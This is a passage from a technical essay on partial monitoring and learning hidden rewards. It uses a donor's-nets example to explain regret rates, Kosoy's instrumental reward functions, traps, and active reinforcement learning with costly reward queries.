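The result took more than a decade. As Bartók and colleagues recount, Piccolboni and Schindelhauer showed in 2001 that regret in any finite game is either linear or at most about $T^{3/4}$, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues lowered the $T^{3/4}$ bound to $T^{2/3}$ in 2006. Antos, Bartók and colleagues (2011) then classified almost all games with two outcomes, which include the donor's game. Bartók and colleagues covered all finite games with independent random outcomes, but for outcomes that an adversary fixes in advance, they left out "degenerate" games,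 which contain duplicate actions or actions that are best only in ties. Lattimore and Szepesvári filled this gap and corrected errors in earlier proofs. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring* (2019) removed the remaining logarithmic factor from the upper bound for easy games.

### The courier's fee

Without the courier, the donor's game is hopeless, because the difference between the two rows of losses, $(1,-1)$, is not a multiple of the only signal row, $(1,1)$. Kosoy's two-hypothesis example is this game with an outcome that never changes, so the same bound applies. Over a million nets, the donor's expected waste is at least 500,000 in at least one of two cases, the one where the north would use them all or the one where the south would.

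Adding the courier makes the game globally observable at any fee, because $(1,-1)$ is his "north" row minus his "south" row. Whether it is also locally observable depends on the fee. At ¾, sending north and sending south are neighbours, and looking is not best at the boundary between them. Only their receipts can be used to compare them, and those are blank, so the game is hard. At ¼, the donor has to compare looking with each way of sending. The difference between looking and sending north is (¼, −¾), which is ¼ of the courier's "north" row minus ¾ of his "south" row. These rows can be used because looking is one of the two actions being compared, so the game is easy.

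When the fee is exactly ½, hiring the courier is never the only best action, but the game is still easy. Hiring ties with both guesses at the boundary between them, so its signals can be used to compare them. *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring* (2019) states the condition in terms of losses. A third action may help to compare two neighbours if its losses are a weighted average of theirs, as (½, ½) is of $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. When the fee is zero, the game is trivial, since the donor can always hire the courier and lose nothing.

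### A million nets

Suppose the courier charges ¾ and the outcomes are independent draws. A simple policy is to hire him for the first $m$ nets and send all the others to the region he named more often. Each look adds at most ¾ to her regret. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in expected loss between the two guesses. If the north would use 52% of the nets, for example, $\Delta$ is 0.04. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that she settles on the wrong region is at most $e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$, so

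$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\tfrac34\,m\;+\;T\,\Delta\,e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$$

She doesn't know $\Delta$, so she has to plan for the worst value. A large gap is easy to detect and a tiny one does little harm. The second term is largest at $\Delta=1/\sqrt m$, which gives

$$\text{regret}\;\le\;\tfrac34\,m\;+\;\frac{T}{\sqrt{e\,m}}$$

For $T=1{,}000{,}000$ the bound is as follows:

| Looks $m$ | Cost of looking, at most | Cost of a wrong choice, at most | Total |
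|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 60,653 | 60,728 |
| 1,000 | 750 | 19,180 | 19,930 |
| 10,000 | 7,500 | 6,065 | 13,565 |
| 100,000 | 75,000 | 1,918 | 76,918 |

The total is lowest, about 12,300, at roughly 5,500 looks. In general, if $m$ grows as $T^{2/3}$, so do both terms. She loses at most 0.014 per net with 10,000 looks, and would lose at most 0.0014 per net with a billion nets and a million looks.

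A better policy can improve the constants but not the exponent. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove this by comparing two worlds that are hard to tell apart. In the donor's case, suppose the north would use either 50.5% or 49.5% of the nets. She needs on the order of 10,000 looks to distinguish these worlds, and she loses about ¼ more with each look than with a guess, or about 2,500 in total. If she looks far less often, she does little better than guess which world she is in. Guessing loses her an average of 0.005 per net over the two worlds, or 5,000 in total. Her loss is of order $T^{2/3}=10{,}000$ either way.

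At a fee of ¼, the difficult cases are instead those where the north would use close to 75% of the nets. If it would use 75.1%, sending north beats looking by just 0.001 per net. Detecting so small a gap takes on the order of a million looks, but each loses her only 0.001, for a total of about 1,000, which is $\sqrt T$. If the gap is 0.1, about a hundred looks are enough, each losing 0.1. *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) says that getting information causes a small loss in easy games and a heavy loss in hard ones. This is right if the loss is measured against the best action near a tie. The courier's fee of ¼ is not small, but near the 75% boundary looking is almost as good as the best action.

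A game can be hard even if each of its actions is best in some circumstances. In Bartók and colleagues' dynamic pricing example, a seller names a price, each buyer has a secret limit, and the seller learns only whether the buyer accepts. Suppose that a refusal loses the seller 2, a sale loses the difference between the buyer's limit and the price, and half the buyers have a limit of 1 and the other half a limit of 3. Asking for 1 and asking for 3 both lose 1 on average, while asking for 2 loses 1.5. Everyone accepts a price of 1, and those who refuse a price of 3 could have a limit of either 1 or 2. The seller must therefore ask for 2 to find out which of the other two prices is better, and loses an extra 0.5 on average each time. A price of 2 would be best if enough buyers had that limit, but it is a poor choice when nearly all buyers have limits of 1 or 3 in roughly equal numbers.

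Looking only at the beginning works when the outcomes are independent draws, but an adversary who fixes the sequence in advance could make the first 10,000 nets misleading. The donor can guard against this by looking at random, with probability 0.01 for each net. She records 100 in favour of the north when the courier says "north", −100 when he says "south", and 0 otherwise. On average, each record equals the true difference between the losses of the two guesses, even though she makes no guess on the rounds when she looks.

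Skalse, Pona and colleagues (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback*, use estimates of this kind for a classifier that outputs a set of possible labels, which should contain the true label at a chosen frequency. In each round the system either outputs such a set or asks for the true label, but cannot do both, so it never finds out whether any set it issued was correct. If it chooses among $K$ thresholds for how many labels to include, asks with probability $\epsilon$ and has a learning rate of $\eta$, its expected regret is at most

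$$\frac{\ln K}{\eta}+\epsilon T+\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}T$$

The middle term accounts for the questions, and the last term grows as questions become rarer and the estimates noisier. With $\epsilon=T^{-1/3}$ and a suitable $\eta$, the bound is of order $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, this means asking in 1% of them, or about 10,000 times. Skalse and colleagues also show that letting the rate of questions depend on past events can't improve the guarantee against such an adversary. In their tests on prompts that might be unsafe for a language model, the system asked for about 5% of the labels. A method that saw every label produced modestly smaller sets for the same reliability.

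### Only differences between competing actions matter

Lattimore and Szepesvári point out that estimating the loss of every action, an obvious way to learn what to do, is impossible even in some easy games. To put their example in the donor's terms, suppose she now loses ½ if her net is wasted, and another ½ if a drought strikes the country, wherever she sends the net. After each net she learns which region would have used it, but never whether there was a drought.

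| Action | South, drought | North, drought | South, no drought | North, no drought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send north | 1 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| Send south | ½ | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Signal | "south" | "north" | "south" | "north" |

The signal "south" covers the first and third outcomes, under which sending north loses 1 and ½. No weighting of the signals can reproduce this difference, so the donor can't estimate the loss of sending north. If there is always a drought, she loses ½ more on every net than if there never is, and she gets the same signals in both cases. However, the difference between the two actions is

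$$(½,-½,½,-½)\;=\;½\,(1,0,1,0)\;-\;½\,(0,1,0,1)$$

which is half the "south" row minus half the "north" row. Her regret grows only as $\sqrt T$. After a million nets she knows almost exactly which region to choose, yet she still can't tell her average utility to within ½. The drought doesn't interfere with learning because it affects both actions equally.

The same reasoning simplifies proofs. *The Price of Partial Information with Switching Costs* (2026) analyses a game with two actions, one that reveals both losses and one that reveals neither. Subtracting the uninformative action's loss from both losses leaves regret unchanged, so the analysis can treat that action's loss as always zero.

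*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) discusses a version of duelling bandits in which the agent picks two options at once and incurs the sum of their losses, but sees only the difference between them. The game is still easy even if the agent never learns the level of the losses.

A great deal of information can also be useless if it omits the difference that determines which action is better. Bartók and colleagues give a game with two actions and six outcomes, in which the signals identify outcomes 1 to 4 but are the same for outcomes 5 and 6. For outcomes 1 to 6 in order, the first action loses 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and the second loses 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose outcome 1 occurs 45% of the time. If the rest are all outcome 5, the first action loses 3.2 on average and the second 3.8. If they are all outcome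 6, the averages are 3.75 and 3.25, so the second action is better. The game is hopeless because the agent cannot distinguish these two cases.

Bartók and colleagues define global observability over all pairs of actions, but Lattimore and Szepesvári require it only for pairs of neighbouring actions. The second condition therefore allows an action that could never be best to have a loss that nobody can estimate. Suppose the donor could also burn her nets, at a loss of at least 1 plus some harm she would never hear about. She wouldn't need to know the size of that harm, because burning the nets could never be her best action.

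### Beyond finite games

The division into four classes requires finitely many actions and outcomes. Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, shows that for every exponent $p$ between ½ and 1, there is a game with infinitely many outcomes whose minimax regret grows as $T^p$, apart from factors that grow more slowly than any power of $T$.

The classification holds again in linear partial monitoring, where each round has a hidden vector and both the loss and the signal of an action are linear functions of it. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision-Making* (2023) extends the classification to such games with finitely many actions and random noise, but leaves open the case of continuously many actions. Di Gennaro and colleagues obtain the rates $\sqrt T$ and $T^{2/3}$ when an adversary chooses the hidden vectors, using an algorithm that is practical to run for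 many such games.

In another extension, the agent sees some information, called a context, before it acts. *Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the first computationally efficient algorithms for this setting that achieve the optimal rates and work with general prediction models, such as nonlinear ones. In hard games, the method usually takes the action that seems best, but in a small share of rounds it picks an action uniformly at random. In easy games, it chooses each action that could be best with a probability that falls as the action's estimated loss rises. The method needs accurate predictions only of the signals, since different distributions of outcomes can produce the same signals.

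Balagopalan and colleagues test the method for easy games on 12,648 yes-or-no questions. A cheap language model answers each question, and the system decides whether to pay for a stronger model's answer. It must pay to find out whether the cheap model was right. The method had a lower average cost than an earlier confidence-bound algorithm at every error penalty they tried. They tuned all the methods using costs known only in hindsight, so a real system might do worse. A policy that explores first and then commits was also competitive, despite its worse theoretical rate. They attribute this to the small number of questions relative to the 138 numbers that described each one.

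Two other papers study which hypothesis classes an agent can learn from partial feedback. In *Partial Feedback Online Learning* (2026), each question has a hidden set of acceptable answers. The learner sees one acceptable answer, but not the whole set or its own loss. In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), the learner chooses the order in which it classifies a collection of items, and gets no feedback when it predicts a negative label. Both papers define a class as learnable if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. When some hypothesis in the class is exactly right, they use the number of mistakes instead of regret.

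In 1999, Aldo Rustichini proposed a weaker standard for hopeless games. It compares the agent with one that knows how often each signal occurs but must still prepare for the worst distribution of outcomes consistent with those frequencies. If the donor has only receipts, the comparison agent would toss a coin for every net and lose ½ on average, and the donor can do the same. Lattimore notes that no finite game is hopeless by this standard, since an agent can always keep its regret to order $T^{2/3}$. However, the donor still hasn't learned where the nets are useful, and she may waste half of them.

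All these settings assume that the agent understands its signals. The donor knows that the courier tells the truth and how much she loses when a net is wasted. Most of the settings also assume that the agent's actions don't affect later outcomes. If nets sent north this year changed how northern families used them next year, or if one bad shipment made the villages refuse any more nets, the four classes would not describe the donor's problem. Paying to see a reward also becomes more complicated when the world has states, because the agent's earlier actions help determine which rewards it can observe.

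## Rewards defined by possible experiments

Partial monitoring mostly leaves out worlds that change in response to the agent. Kosoy's 2019 essay includes such worlds and restricts the reward instead. The reward can stay hidden at every step, but there must be some experiment the agent could use to estimate it. The experiment may take many steps and may destroy what it measures.

The states of a POMDP are only labels, so two states can have different rewards even when the world behaves identically in both, as in the example with the blank observation. To prevent this, Kosoy defines a state by how the world would respond to everything the agent could do from then on, and lets the reward depend only on the state defined this way.

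### Instrumental states

An instrumental state with a horizon of $n$ steps describes how the world would respond to every course of action over the next $n$ steps, and includes nothing else. The definition builds these states up one step at a time:

- With no steps left there is nothing to describe, so the set $IS_0$ is a single point.
- A state in $IS_{n+1}$ gives, for each action, a distribution over observations and, for each observation that can occur, the state in $IS_n$ that comes next.

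Suppose the donor can pay for an inspection of either a northern or a southern village, and the inspector reports whether the net there is in use. She has two actions and two possible observations. With one inspection left, her instrumental state consists of the probability $p_1$ that an inspection in the north would find the net in use and the corresponding probability $p_2$ for the south. Each can take any value from 0 to 1 regardless of the other, so $IS_1$ is a square.

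Different probability distributions over the four ways the two nets could be can give the same state. The centre of the square, (½, ½), is an even mixture of the corners (1, 1) and (0, 0), where both nets are in use or neither is. It is also an even mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1), where exactly one is. In both cases an inspector has a 50% chance of finding a net in use, whichever village he visits, so he can't distinguish the two mixtures with a single inspection. The set of all distributions over a finite list is a simplex, which is a triangle for three items and a tetrahedron for four. Each point of a simplex is a mixture of the corners in exactly one way, so the square is not a simplex. If the agent has only one possible action, the set of states is a simplex, because a state is then a distribution over sequences of observations.

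Longer horizons require many more numbers. With two inspections left, each possible first inspection requires the probability of a good report and, after each of the two reports, another pair like $(p_1,p_2)$. That makes five numbers for each first inspection and ten in all. With three inspections left, the total is 42.

Mixing two states takes care when there are later steps, because each observation can change their weights. Suppose the donor gives even odds to two states, and an inspection in the north would find the net in use with probability 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. In the mixture, the probability is 0.5. If the inspection finds the net in use, Bayes's rule makes the first state nine times as likely as the second, so the mixture's continuation is 90% the first state's and 10% the second's. Kosoy's definition stores each continuation multiplied by the probability of reaching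 it, so a plain weighted average of two states gives the right probabilities at every later step.

A state for an unlimited future, an element of $IS_\omega$, is a sequence of these descriptions, one for each horizon. Each description matches the next one with its last step removed. $IS_\omega$ contains every possible environment, including random ones. Any two different elements give different probabilities to some observations under at least one policy, so observationally equivalent hypotheses start in the same instrumental state. In the example with the blank observation, the worthless state and the good one are the same instrumental state, in which every action produces a blank forever, so a reward defined on instrumental states can't distinguish them.

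### Mixtures and lotteries

A reward function $R$ is affine if the reward of a mixture is the same mixture of the rewards:

$$R\bigl(p\mu+(1-p)\nu\bigr)=p\,R(\mu)+(1-p)\,R(\nu)$$

On the square, the affine functions are those of the form $c_0+c_1p_1+c_2p_2$.

Kosoy requires rewards to have this property because no experiment can distinguish a mixture of two states from a lottery that puts the agent in one state or the other. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a rational agent values a lottery with known probabilities at its expected utility. If the mixed state had any other value, the reward would again depend on a difference that no experiment can detect.

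The centre of the square shows what goes wrong otherwise. The donor might care about the share of the two villages with a net in use, which averages $(p_1+p_2)/2$, or she might try to use the product $p_1p_2$ as her reward.

| How she arrives at (½, ½) | Value by $(p_1+p_2)/2$ | Value by $p_1p_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Even lottery between both nets in use and neither | ½ | ½ |
| Even lottery between north only and south only | ½ | 0 |
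| Formula applied directly to (½, ½) | ½ | ¼ |

The product gives three values to one state, so it doesn't qualify as a reward. But if she can inspect the north and then the south, and the nets stay as they are between visits, the probability of two good reports captures what she presumably wanted from the product. That probability is ½ for the first lottery, 0 for the second and ¼ if the conditions of the two villages are independent. These are three different two-step states, and the probability is an affine function of the two-step state. Whether she can consistently value having both villages protected thus depends on whether anyone could check both.

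### Experiments that end

A second definition starts from the experiment. Take a policy $\pi$ that can also choose to stop, and that does stop with probability 1 in every possible environment. Let $r(h)$ be a bounded score for the history $h$ it has produced by then. The expected score, if the experiment begins in state $\mu$, is

$$R(\mu)=\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\mu^\pi}\bigl[r(h)\bigr]$$

Kosoy's Theorem 1 shows that the two definitions are equivalent. The expected score of any such experiment is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state. Conversely, for every continuous affine reward with values between 0 and 1, some such experiment, with scores between −2 and 2, has an expected score equal to the reward in every state. Kosoy calls these functions instrumental reward functions. The score is an unbiased estimate of the reward in the state where the experiment began, although the score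 from a single run may be far from the reward.

To estimate $(p_1+p_2)/2$, the donor tosses a coin, sends the inspector to the village it picks, and scores 1 for a good report and 0 for a bad one. Her expected score equals this average, even though the inspector visits only one village. The same method works with unequal weights. If the reward is $0.1+0.6p_1+0.2p_2$, she sends the inspector north with probability ¾ and south with probability ¼, and scores 0.9 for a good report and 0.1 for a bad one. The expected score is $0.1+0.8(¾p_1+¼p_2)$, which equals the reward.

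For the first half of the theorem, the expected score is affine because the probabilities of histories mix in the same proportions as the states do. It is continuous because the probability that the experiment lasts more than $n$ steps goes to zero uniformly over all environments. Otherwise, for some fixed positive probability and ever larger $n$, there would be environments in which the experiment lasted more than $n$ steps with at least that probability. Because $IS_\omega$ is compact, some of these environments would converge to one in which the experiment had a positive probability of never ending, which the definition rules out. For example, the definition excludes inspecting the north until a net is found in use, because in some environments none ever is.

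For the second half, Kosoy begins with rewards that depend on only finitely many steps. At each step, the experiment picks an action with probability proportional to how much the reward can vary with the response to that action, as in the example with weights 0.6 and 0.2. A general continuous reward is the limit of such finite ones, so it equals a first approximation plus a series of corrections, each depending on more steps than the last. Kosoy chooses the approximations so that the maximum sizes of the corrections add up to less than 1. The experiment picks one term of the series at random, with probability proportional to its size, and measures only that term. Rescaling the score to compensate for the random choice multiplies it by less than 2, which is why the score ranges from −2 to 2.

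For example, suppose the net is inspected every month in the north. Let $q_k$ be the chance that the $k$-th inspection finds it in use, and let the reward be $\tfrac12 q_1+\tfrac14 q_2+\tfrac18 q_3+\dots$. The donor tosses a coin until it comes up heads. If that takes $k$ tosses, she pays for $k$ inspections and scores only the last report. The experiment takes two inspections on average, although the reward depends on the entire future.

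Continuity excludes rewards that depend on the future but not on any finite part of it, such as the long-run share of nets in use. Two environments can give the same results for the first million inspections but have long-run shares of 0 and 1. The long-run share is still affine, but no experiment that ends can estimate it.

An experiment that is sure to end can still take infinitely long on average, which would make it impractical for an agent to repeat. Kosoy proves that the expected duration can be kept below a fixed limit if the influence of events $n$ steps ahead shrinks at least as fast as $\lambda^n$ for some $\lambda$ below 1. In the coin example, $\lambda$ is ½.

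A measurement can also destroy what it measures. Kosoy describes an agent that wants paperclips to exist inside a closed box. Levers on the outside control manipulators that can shape scrap metal into clips. Mice inside the box keep disturbing the work, and the sounds from the box give only hints about the result. The agent can open a shutter and look in, but this makes the manipulators flail and ruin the metal. It can learn which sequences of levers work by looking occasionally, but it must keep the shutter closed most of the time to have any paperclips, so it never sees the clips it succeeds in making.

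### Learning what an observed state is worth

Kosoy proves a regret bound for a simplified setting in which the agent observes the state at every step but doesn't know the state's reward. In the essay's example, a robot must sort gold and silver balls into bins by weight. It sees every ball, bin and colour, but doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver, so it can't tell whether a neatly sorted bin has a reward of 1 or 0. It can find out by doing a physical experiment on a ball. The reward in an observed state $s$ is a function of $s$ and the instrumental state that $s$ stands for, and that instrumental state depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

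Theorem 2 concerns the average Bayesian regret $\mathcal{R}(\gamma)$. There is a family of policies for which

$$\limsup_{\gamma\to1}\;\frac{\mathcal{R}(\gamma)}{\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t_{\mathrm{est}})(D_{\mathrm{MB}}+1)(D_{\mathrm{RVO}}+1)\,(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}}\;\le\;C$$

The constant $C$ is the same for all problems of this kind. The other quantities describe the problem:

- $t_{\mathrm{est}}$ is the longest expected duration of the experiment that measures the reward, over all states and environments.
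- $\tau$, the maximal bias span, is the most total reward that starting in the worst state rather than the best can cost an agent that knows the true hypothesis, in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.
- $D_{\mathrm{MB}}$, the Minkowski–Bouligand dimension, measures the size of the set of possible reward functions. If it takes about $\epsilon^{-D}$ functions to approximate all of them to within $\epsilon$, the dimension is $D$.
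- $D_{\mathrm{RVO}}$, named after Russo, Van Roy and Osband, is roughly the length of the longest list of states in which the rewards of the earlier states never settle the reward of the next.

Kosoy introduced both dimensions into this line of work in an earlier essay, *Dimensional regret without resets*. A finite set of reward functions has $D_{\mathrm{MB}}=0$, and neither dimension can exceed the number of states when the functions are rewards. If the robot has only two hypotheses about which of two metals is heavier, $D_{\mathrm{RVO}}$ is at most 1, because a single informative weighing shows which one is true. The dimensions then contribute a factor of at most 2 under the root. If the rewards of a thousand states could be anything, the factor could be about a million, which makes the bound about 80 times larger than with two hypotheses.

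The policies come from a modified form of posterior sampling, a standard method in which the agent acts on a hypothesis drawn at random from its current beliefs. The agent repeats three steps:

1. It draws a hypothesis, with a probability equal to its current credence in it.
2. It follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true, for a random number of steps between 1 and $2T-1$.
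3. It runs the experiment that measures the reward of the state it has reached, and updates its beliefs.

Kosoy added the third step. The robot might sort for a while as if gold were heavier, weigh a ball, and then sort according to what it found. The number of steps is random so that the agent measures a fair sample of the states it visits. If the world cycled through ten states and every run lasted exactly ten steps, the agent could keep measuring the same state and never learn about the other nine.

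The average run length $T$ trades off two losses. Each interruption loses the agent at most about $\tau+t_{\mathrm{est}}$ in reward and position, or $(\tau+t_{\mathrm{est}})/T$ per step. Longer runs reduce this loss but provide fewer measurements, and the loss from the agent's errors about the reward grows as $\sqrt{T}$. The two losses balance when $T$ grows as the cube root of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$, up to logarithmic factors. With $\tau+t_{\mathrm{est}}=10$ and a one-dimensional problem ($D_{\mathrm{MB}}=0$, $D_{\mathrm{RVO}}=1$), Kosoy's formula for $T$ gives runs of about 190 steps for a horizon of a million, and thus about 5,000 measurements, and runs of about 1,700 steps for a horizon of a billion.

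### The price of not seeing the reward

If the agent perceives its reward, it doesn't need the interruptions. For that case, *Dimensional regret without resets* proves a bound on average regret that shrinks as $(1-\gamma)^{1/2}$, up to a logarithmic factor, instead of $(1-\gamma)^{1/3}$. The square root is the usual rate elsewhere in reinforcement learning. Moradipari, Pedramfar and colleagues obtain it for posterior sampling in tasks divided into episodes, in *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning*.

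To compare the two rates, set every constant and parameter to 1:

| Horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Average regret, perceived reward | Average regret, measured reward |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.097 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0037 | 0.024 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.00014 | 0.0027 |

On this scale, the agent that perceives its reward needs a horizon of about 117,000 steps to reduce its average regret to 0.01, and the agent that has to measure needs about 16.6 million. The absolute numbers mean little because the theorems don't give the value of $C$, but the ratio between the columns keeps growing.

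The cube root may also understate the difficulty at realistic horizons. The bound in Theorem 2 doesn't depend on how many transition probabilities the agent must learn, even though it has to learn those too. Kosoy explains that their contribution shrinks as a square root and so disappears from the limit. But the coefficient of that square-root term can be enormous, because the dimensions of a class of transition probabilities may grow with the number of states, and a realistic model can have exponentially many states. If the coefficient were a hundred times that of the cube-root term, the cube-root term would not exceed the square-root term until the horizon reached about 31 trillion steps.

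Theorem 2 is only an upper bound, but its exponent probably can't be improved in general, because the courier's game at a fee of ¾, a hard game of partial monitoring, fits this setting. The observed state records whether the last net went north, south or with the courier. The reward for sending it north is the probability that the courier, if hired, would name the north. The minimax regret per net in that game shrinks only as $T^{-1/3}$, so no policy can guarantee a better rate for every value of that probability.

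But the theorem is about an average over a fixed prior, and near-ties, which make the game hard, are rare under most priors. If the donor considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely and has a million nets, she can hire the courier for the first 1,414 and then commit to one region. By the same inequality as before, her Bayesian regret is at most about 1,400, compared with the worst-case guarantee of 12,300. With this prior her total regret grows only as $\sqrt{T}$, so posterior sampling with regular interruptions can do much worse than her best strategy. Similarly, the theorem's algorithm keeps the robot with two hypotheses weighing balls long after the robot knows the answer.

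The theorem also holds the reward function fixed while $\gamma$ approaches 1. Kosoy leaves open what happens if the reward depends on longer experiments as the agent becomes more patient.

### Traps

The bound is useful only if $\tau$ is finite, which is a strong requirement. *Dimensional regret without resets* explains that the agent then can't lose any long-term value. An earlier, weaker condition required only that no action lower long-term value in expectation. When $\tau$ is finite, each mistake loses a limited amount of reward, and the best attainable long-run average reward is the same from every state.

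The requirement applies to the experiments too. The agent with the box loses its paperclips each time it opens the shutter, but it can make more. If the first look jammed the manipulators for good, the agent could still measure its reward once, but it would then have no paperclips and no way to make more. An instrumental reward function guarantees that a measurement exists, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent can recover from making it.

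### Rewards after the agent's death

Death is normally a trap, but it also causes a problem with the definition of the reward, because the theory assumes that actions and observations go on forever. The simplest way to include death is to add a blank observation that the agent receives at every step after it dies and never before. All the ways of being dead then produce the same observations, so they are one instrumental state with one fixed reward, $c$.

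This doesn't suit the bodyguard robot that can save a person only by stepping in front of the bullets. Stepping forward is worth $c$ per time step whether or not the person escapes, so the robot's decision can't depend on whether the sacrifice has a 90% chance of succeeding or none. Suppose the person will die if the robot holds back. If $c$ is lower than the value of carrying on without the person, the robot will never sacrifice itself. If $c$ is higher, it will sacrifice itself even when that can't save the person.

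Kosoy considers letting the robot continue as a "ghost" that still receives observations of the real world but whose actions have no effect. The robot could then be in different instrumental states after death, with different rewards. An agent that favours simple hypotheses might even come to believe something like this. If it has watched a room through a camera, the simplest continuation of its experience could be more footage of the same room, whether or not the camera still exists. Kosoy calls the idea very fragile and doubts that it would produce reasonable behaviour.

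If hidden "dead" states had rewards, the robot could weigh its sacrifice, but it would have no guarantee of learning. Kosoy thinks that an adviser who knows the traps could restore the guarantee. The rewards of dead states could then be arbitrary, but the rewards of living states would still have to depend only on the instrumental state, and the agent would need a safe way to measure them. Death would also have to be permanent, and the agent's actions could have no effect after it. Kosoy considers it plausible that a regret bound is provable under such assumptions, but the essay doesn't prove one.

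Kosoy speculates that the same idea applies to people. Someone who dies for their family or for the greater good can't have learned from experience what the world is like without them. They may have learned from others how to value such a world, with society as the adviser. This could explain why individuals sacrifice themselves, but not why humanity as a whole would, since nobody would be left to advise it. Kosoy finds this limit intuitive.

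### Rewards that need a memory

Kosoy calls a broader class of rewards semi-instrumental. These may depend on the history so far as well as on the current instrumental state, but they must still be continuous and affine in the state. For example, the donor might value a net in use only if it is in the region where she sent her first gift. She can measure this with one inspection as long as she remembers where the first gift went. If she forgets, she may have no experiment left that would let her find out. The reward in Theorem 2 is a limited version of this, because it depends on both the observed label of the current state and what the label stands for.

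The broader class can make any behaviour look rational. For example, suppose a donor throws every net into the sea, and her reward is 1 as long as her history contains nothing but nets thrown into the sea, and 0 forever after the first exception. This reward is trivially affine because it doesn't depend on the state of the world, and her policy is optimal under every prior. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* makes the same point about utility functions in general. Kosoy therefore regards the narrower class as the better model of goal-directed behaviour, since an instrumental reward depends only on the state of the environment.

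This argument needs a qualification, because a constant reward is also instrumental and makes every policy optimal. Instrumental and semi-instrumental rewards differ in which policies they can make strictly better than the alternatives. If two actions leave the world in the same instrumental state, no instrumental reward can favour one over the other, whereas a semi-instrumental reward can favour whichever action the agent took.

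### Hidden states

Kosoy defines instrumental rewards for every POMDP but proves Theorem 2 only for observed states, and leaves the general case to a later essay because it is technically complex. When states are hidden, the agent doesn't know exactly which state an experiment began in, so it can't simply average the score with earlier scores from that state.

The 2021 result by Xiong, Chen and colleagues on hidden rewards covers part of this gap. Their method reaches a similar rate, but only if the agent already knows which hidden states are good. Kosoy's robot doesn't know which metal is heavier, so it doesn't know which arrangements of the balls are good. It has to learn both through its experiments.

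In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* described learnability as established for instrumental rewards and "very likely" for semi-instrumental ones. For rewards on hidden states in general, it proposes extending partial monitoring to worlds with states, so that a problem's structure would show which rate of learning is possible. It also identifies a special case in which an agent that knows the model can compute its optimal policy efficiently. In this case, the history of actions and observations always determines the model's current state, and the reward depends on a translation of that state into the terms in which the agent's goals are stated. This result doesn't show that the agent can learn which model is right.

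According to the same overview, a practical drawback of instrumental rewards is that there is no simple, natural way to write one down. People usually state what they value in terms of a model of the world, such as the number of people who have malaria, and not as the expected score of an experiment. The overview lists as an open problem which rewards stated in terms of a model have an equivalent stated as an expected score. This problem is closely related to how to carry a reward over from one model of the world to another.

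## Feedback that must be requested from instruments or people

An agent can often learn a reward just by requesting it. In a clinical trial, the reward is the patient's health, and the doctors have to order an expensive test to learn it. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study the simplest version of this problem, which they first presented at a workshop in 2016. At every step, the agent chooses an action and decides whether to observe the resulting reward at a fixed cost $c$. It receives the reward either way. Kosoy treats this as a special case of instrumental rewards, in which the experiment that reveals the reward is instantaneous and always has the same cost.

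### Paying to see the reward

Suppose the donor can pay a field worker $c$ for a report on the net she has just sent. Let $\mu^*$ be the average reward of the better region, $R_t$ the reward from net $t$, and $Q_t$ a number that is 1 if she pays for a report and 0 if she doesn't. Her expected regret over $n$ nets is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{n}\bigl(\mu^*-R_t+c\,Q_t\bigr)\right]$$

In partial monitoring terms, this is a hard game at any positive cost. The courier's game became easy when his fee was low because he also delivered the net to the right region. A report doesn't change what happens to the net it describes, so buying one always yields $c$ less than taking the same action without it. Worst-case regret therefore grows as $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ in a bandit problem with free reports.

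The best strategy is to buy reports for a while and then stop for good. If the donor buys no report for one net, she faces the next with the same information, and fewer nets remain that a new report could help her place. It is hard to know when to stop. Krueger and colleagues point out that posterior sampling can't determine this, because paying isn't the best action under any hypothesis the agent might draw. Estimating the value of one more report doesn't work either. A single report rarely changes which region looks better, so its estimated value is close to zero and the donor stops too early.

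Their own rule estimates how many more reports it would take to reverse the current ranking. If the second-place region has $k$ reports and trails by $\Delta$, the estimate is about $2\bigl((k+1)\Delta\bigr)^2$. With 24 reports and a gap of 0.2, that is 50 more reports, which cost 5 at $c=0.1$. In the simplest version of the rule, the donor keeps buying reports as long as this cost is less than what she expects to lose by committing now. If she expects to lose 0.01 per net, she continues with 1,000 nets left, because she would lose 10, and stops with 400 left, because she would lose only 4. In simulations of 10,000 rounds, the rule never quite beat the best competing method, but it was more reliable across different costs.

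In a world with multiple states, the agent can make fewer requests by choosing where to ask. For example, every game of chess begins from the same position, so the reward for that position can't affect any choice. Krueger and colleagues test this with a long corridor that forks at the end, where only the rewards of the two final states are worth asking about. Methods that estimated the value of each reward separately did better there than methods that requested the same number of reports in every state. They did worse in a plain chain of states, where they asked too often. Schulze and Evans (2018), in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, consider the opposite case, where the fork comes early. Every later reward then affects the first choice, so the agent should ask everywhere.

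### A monitor with its own state

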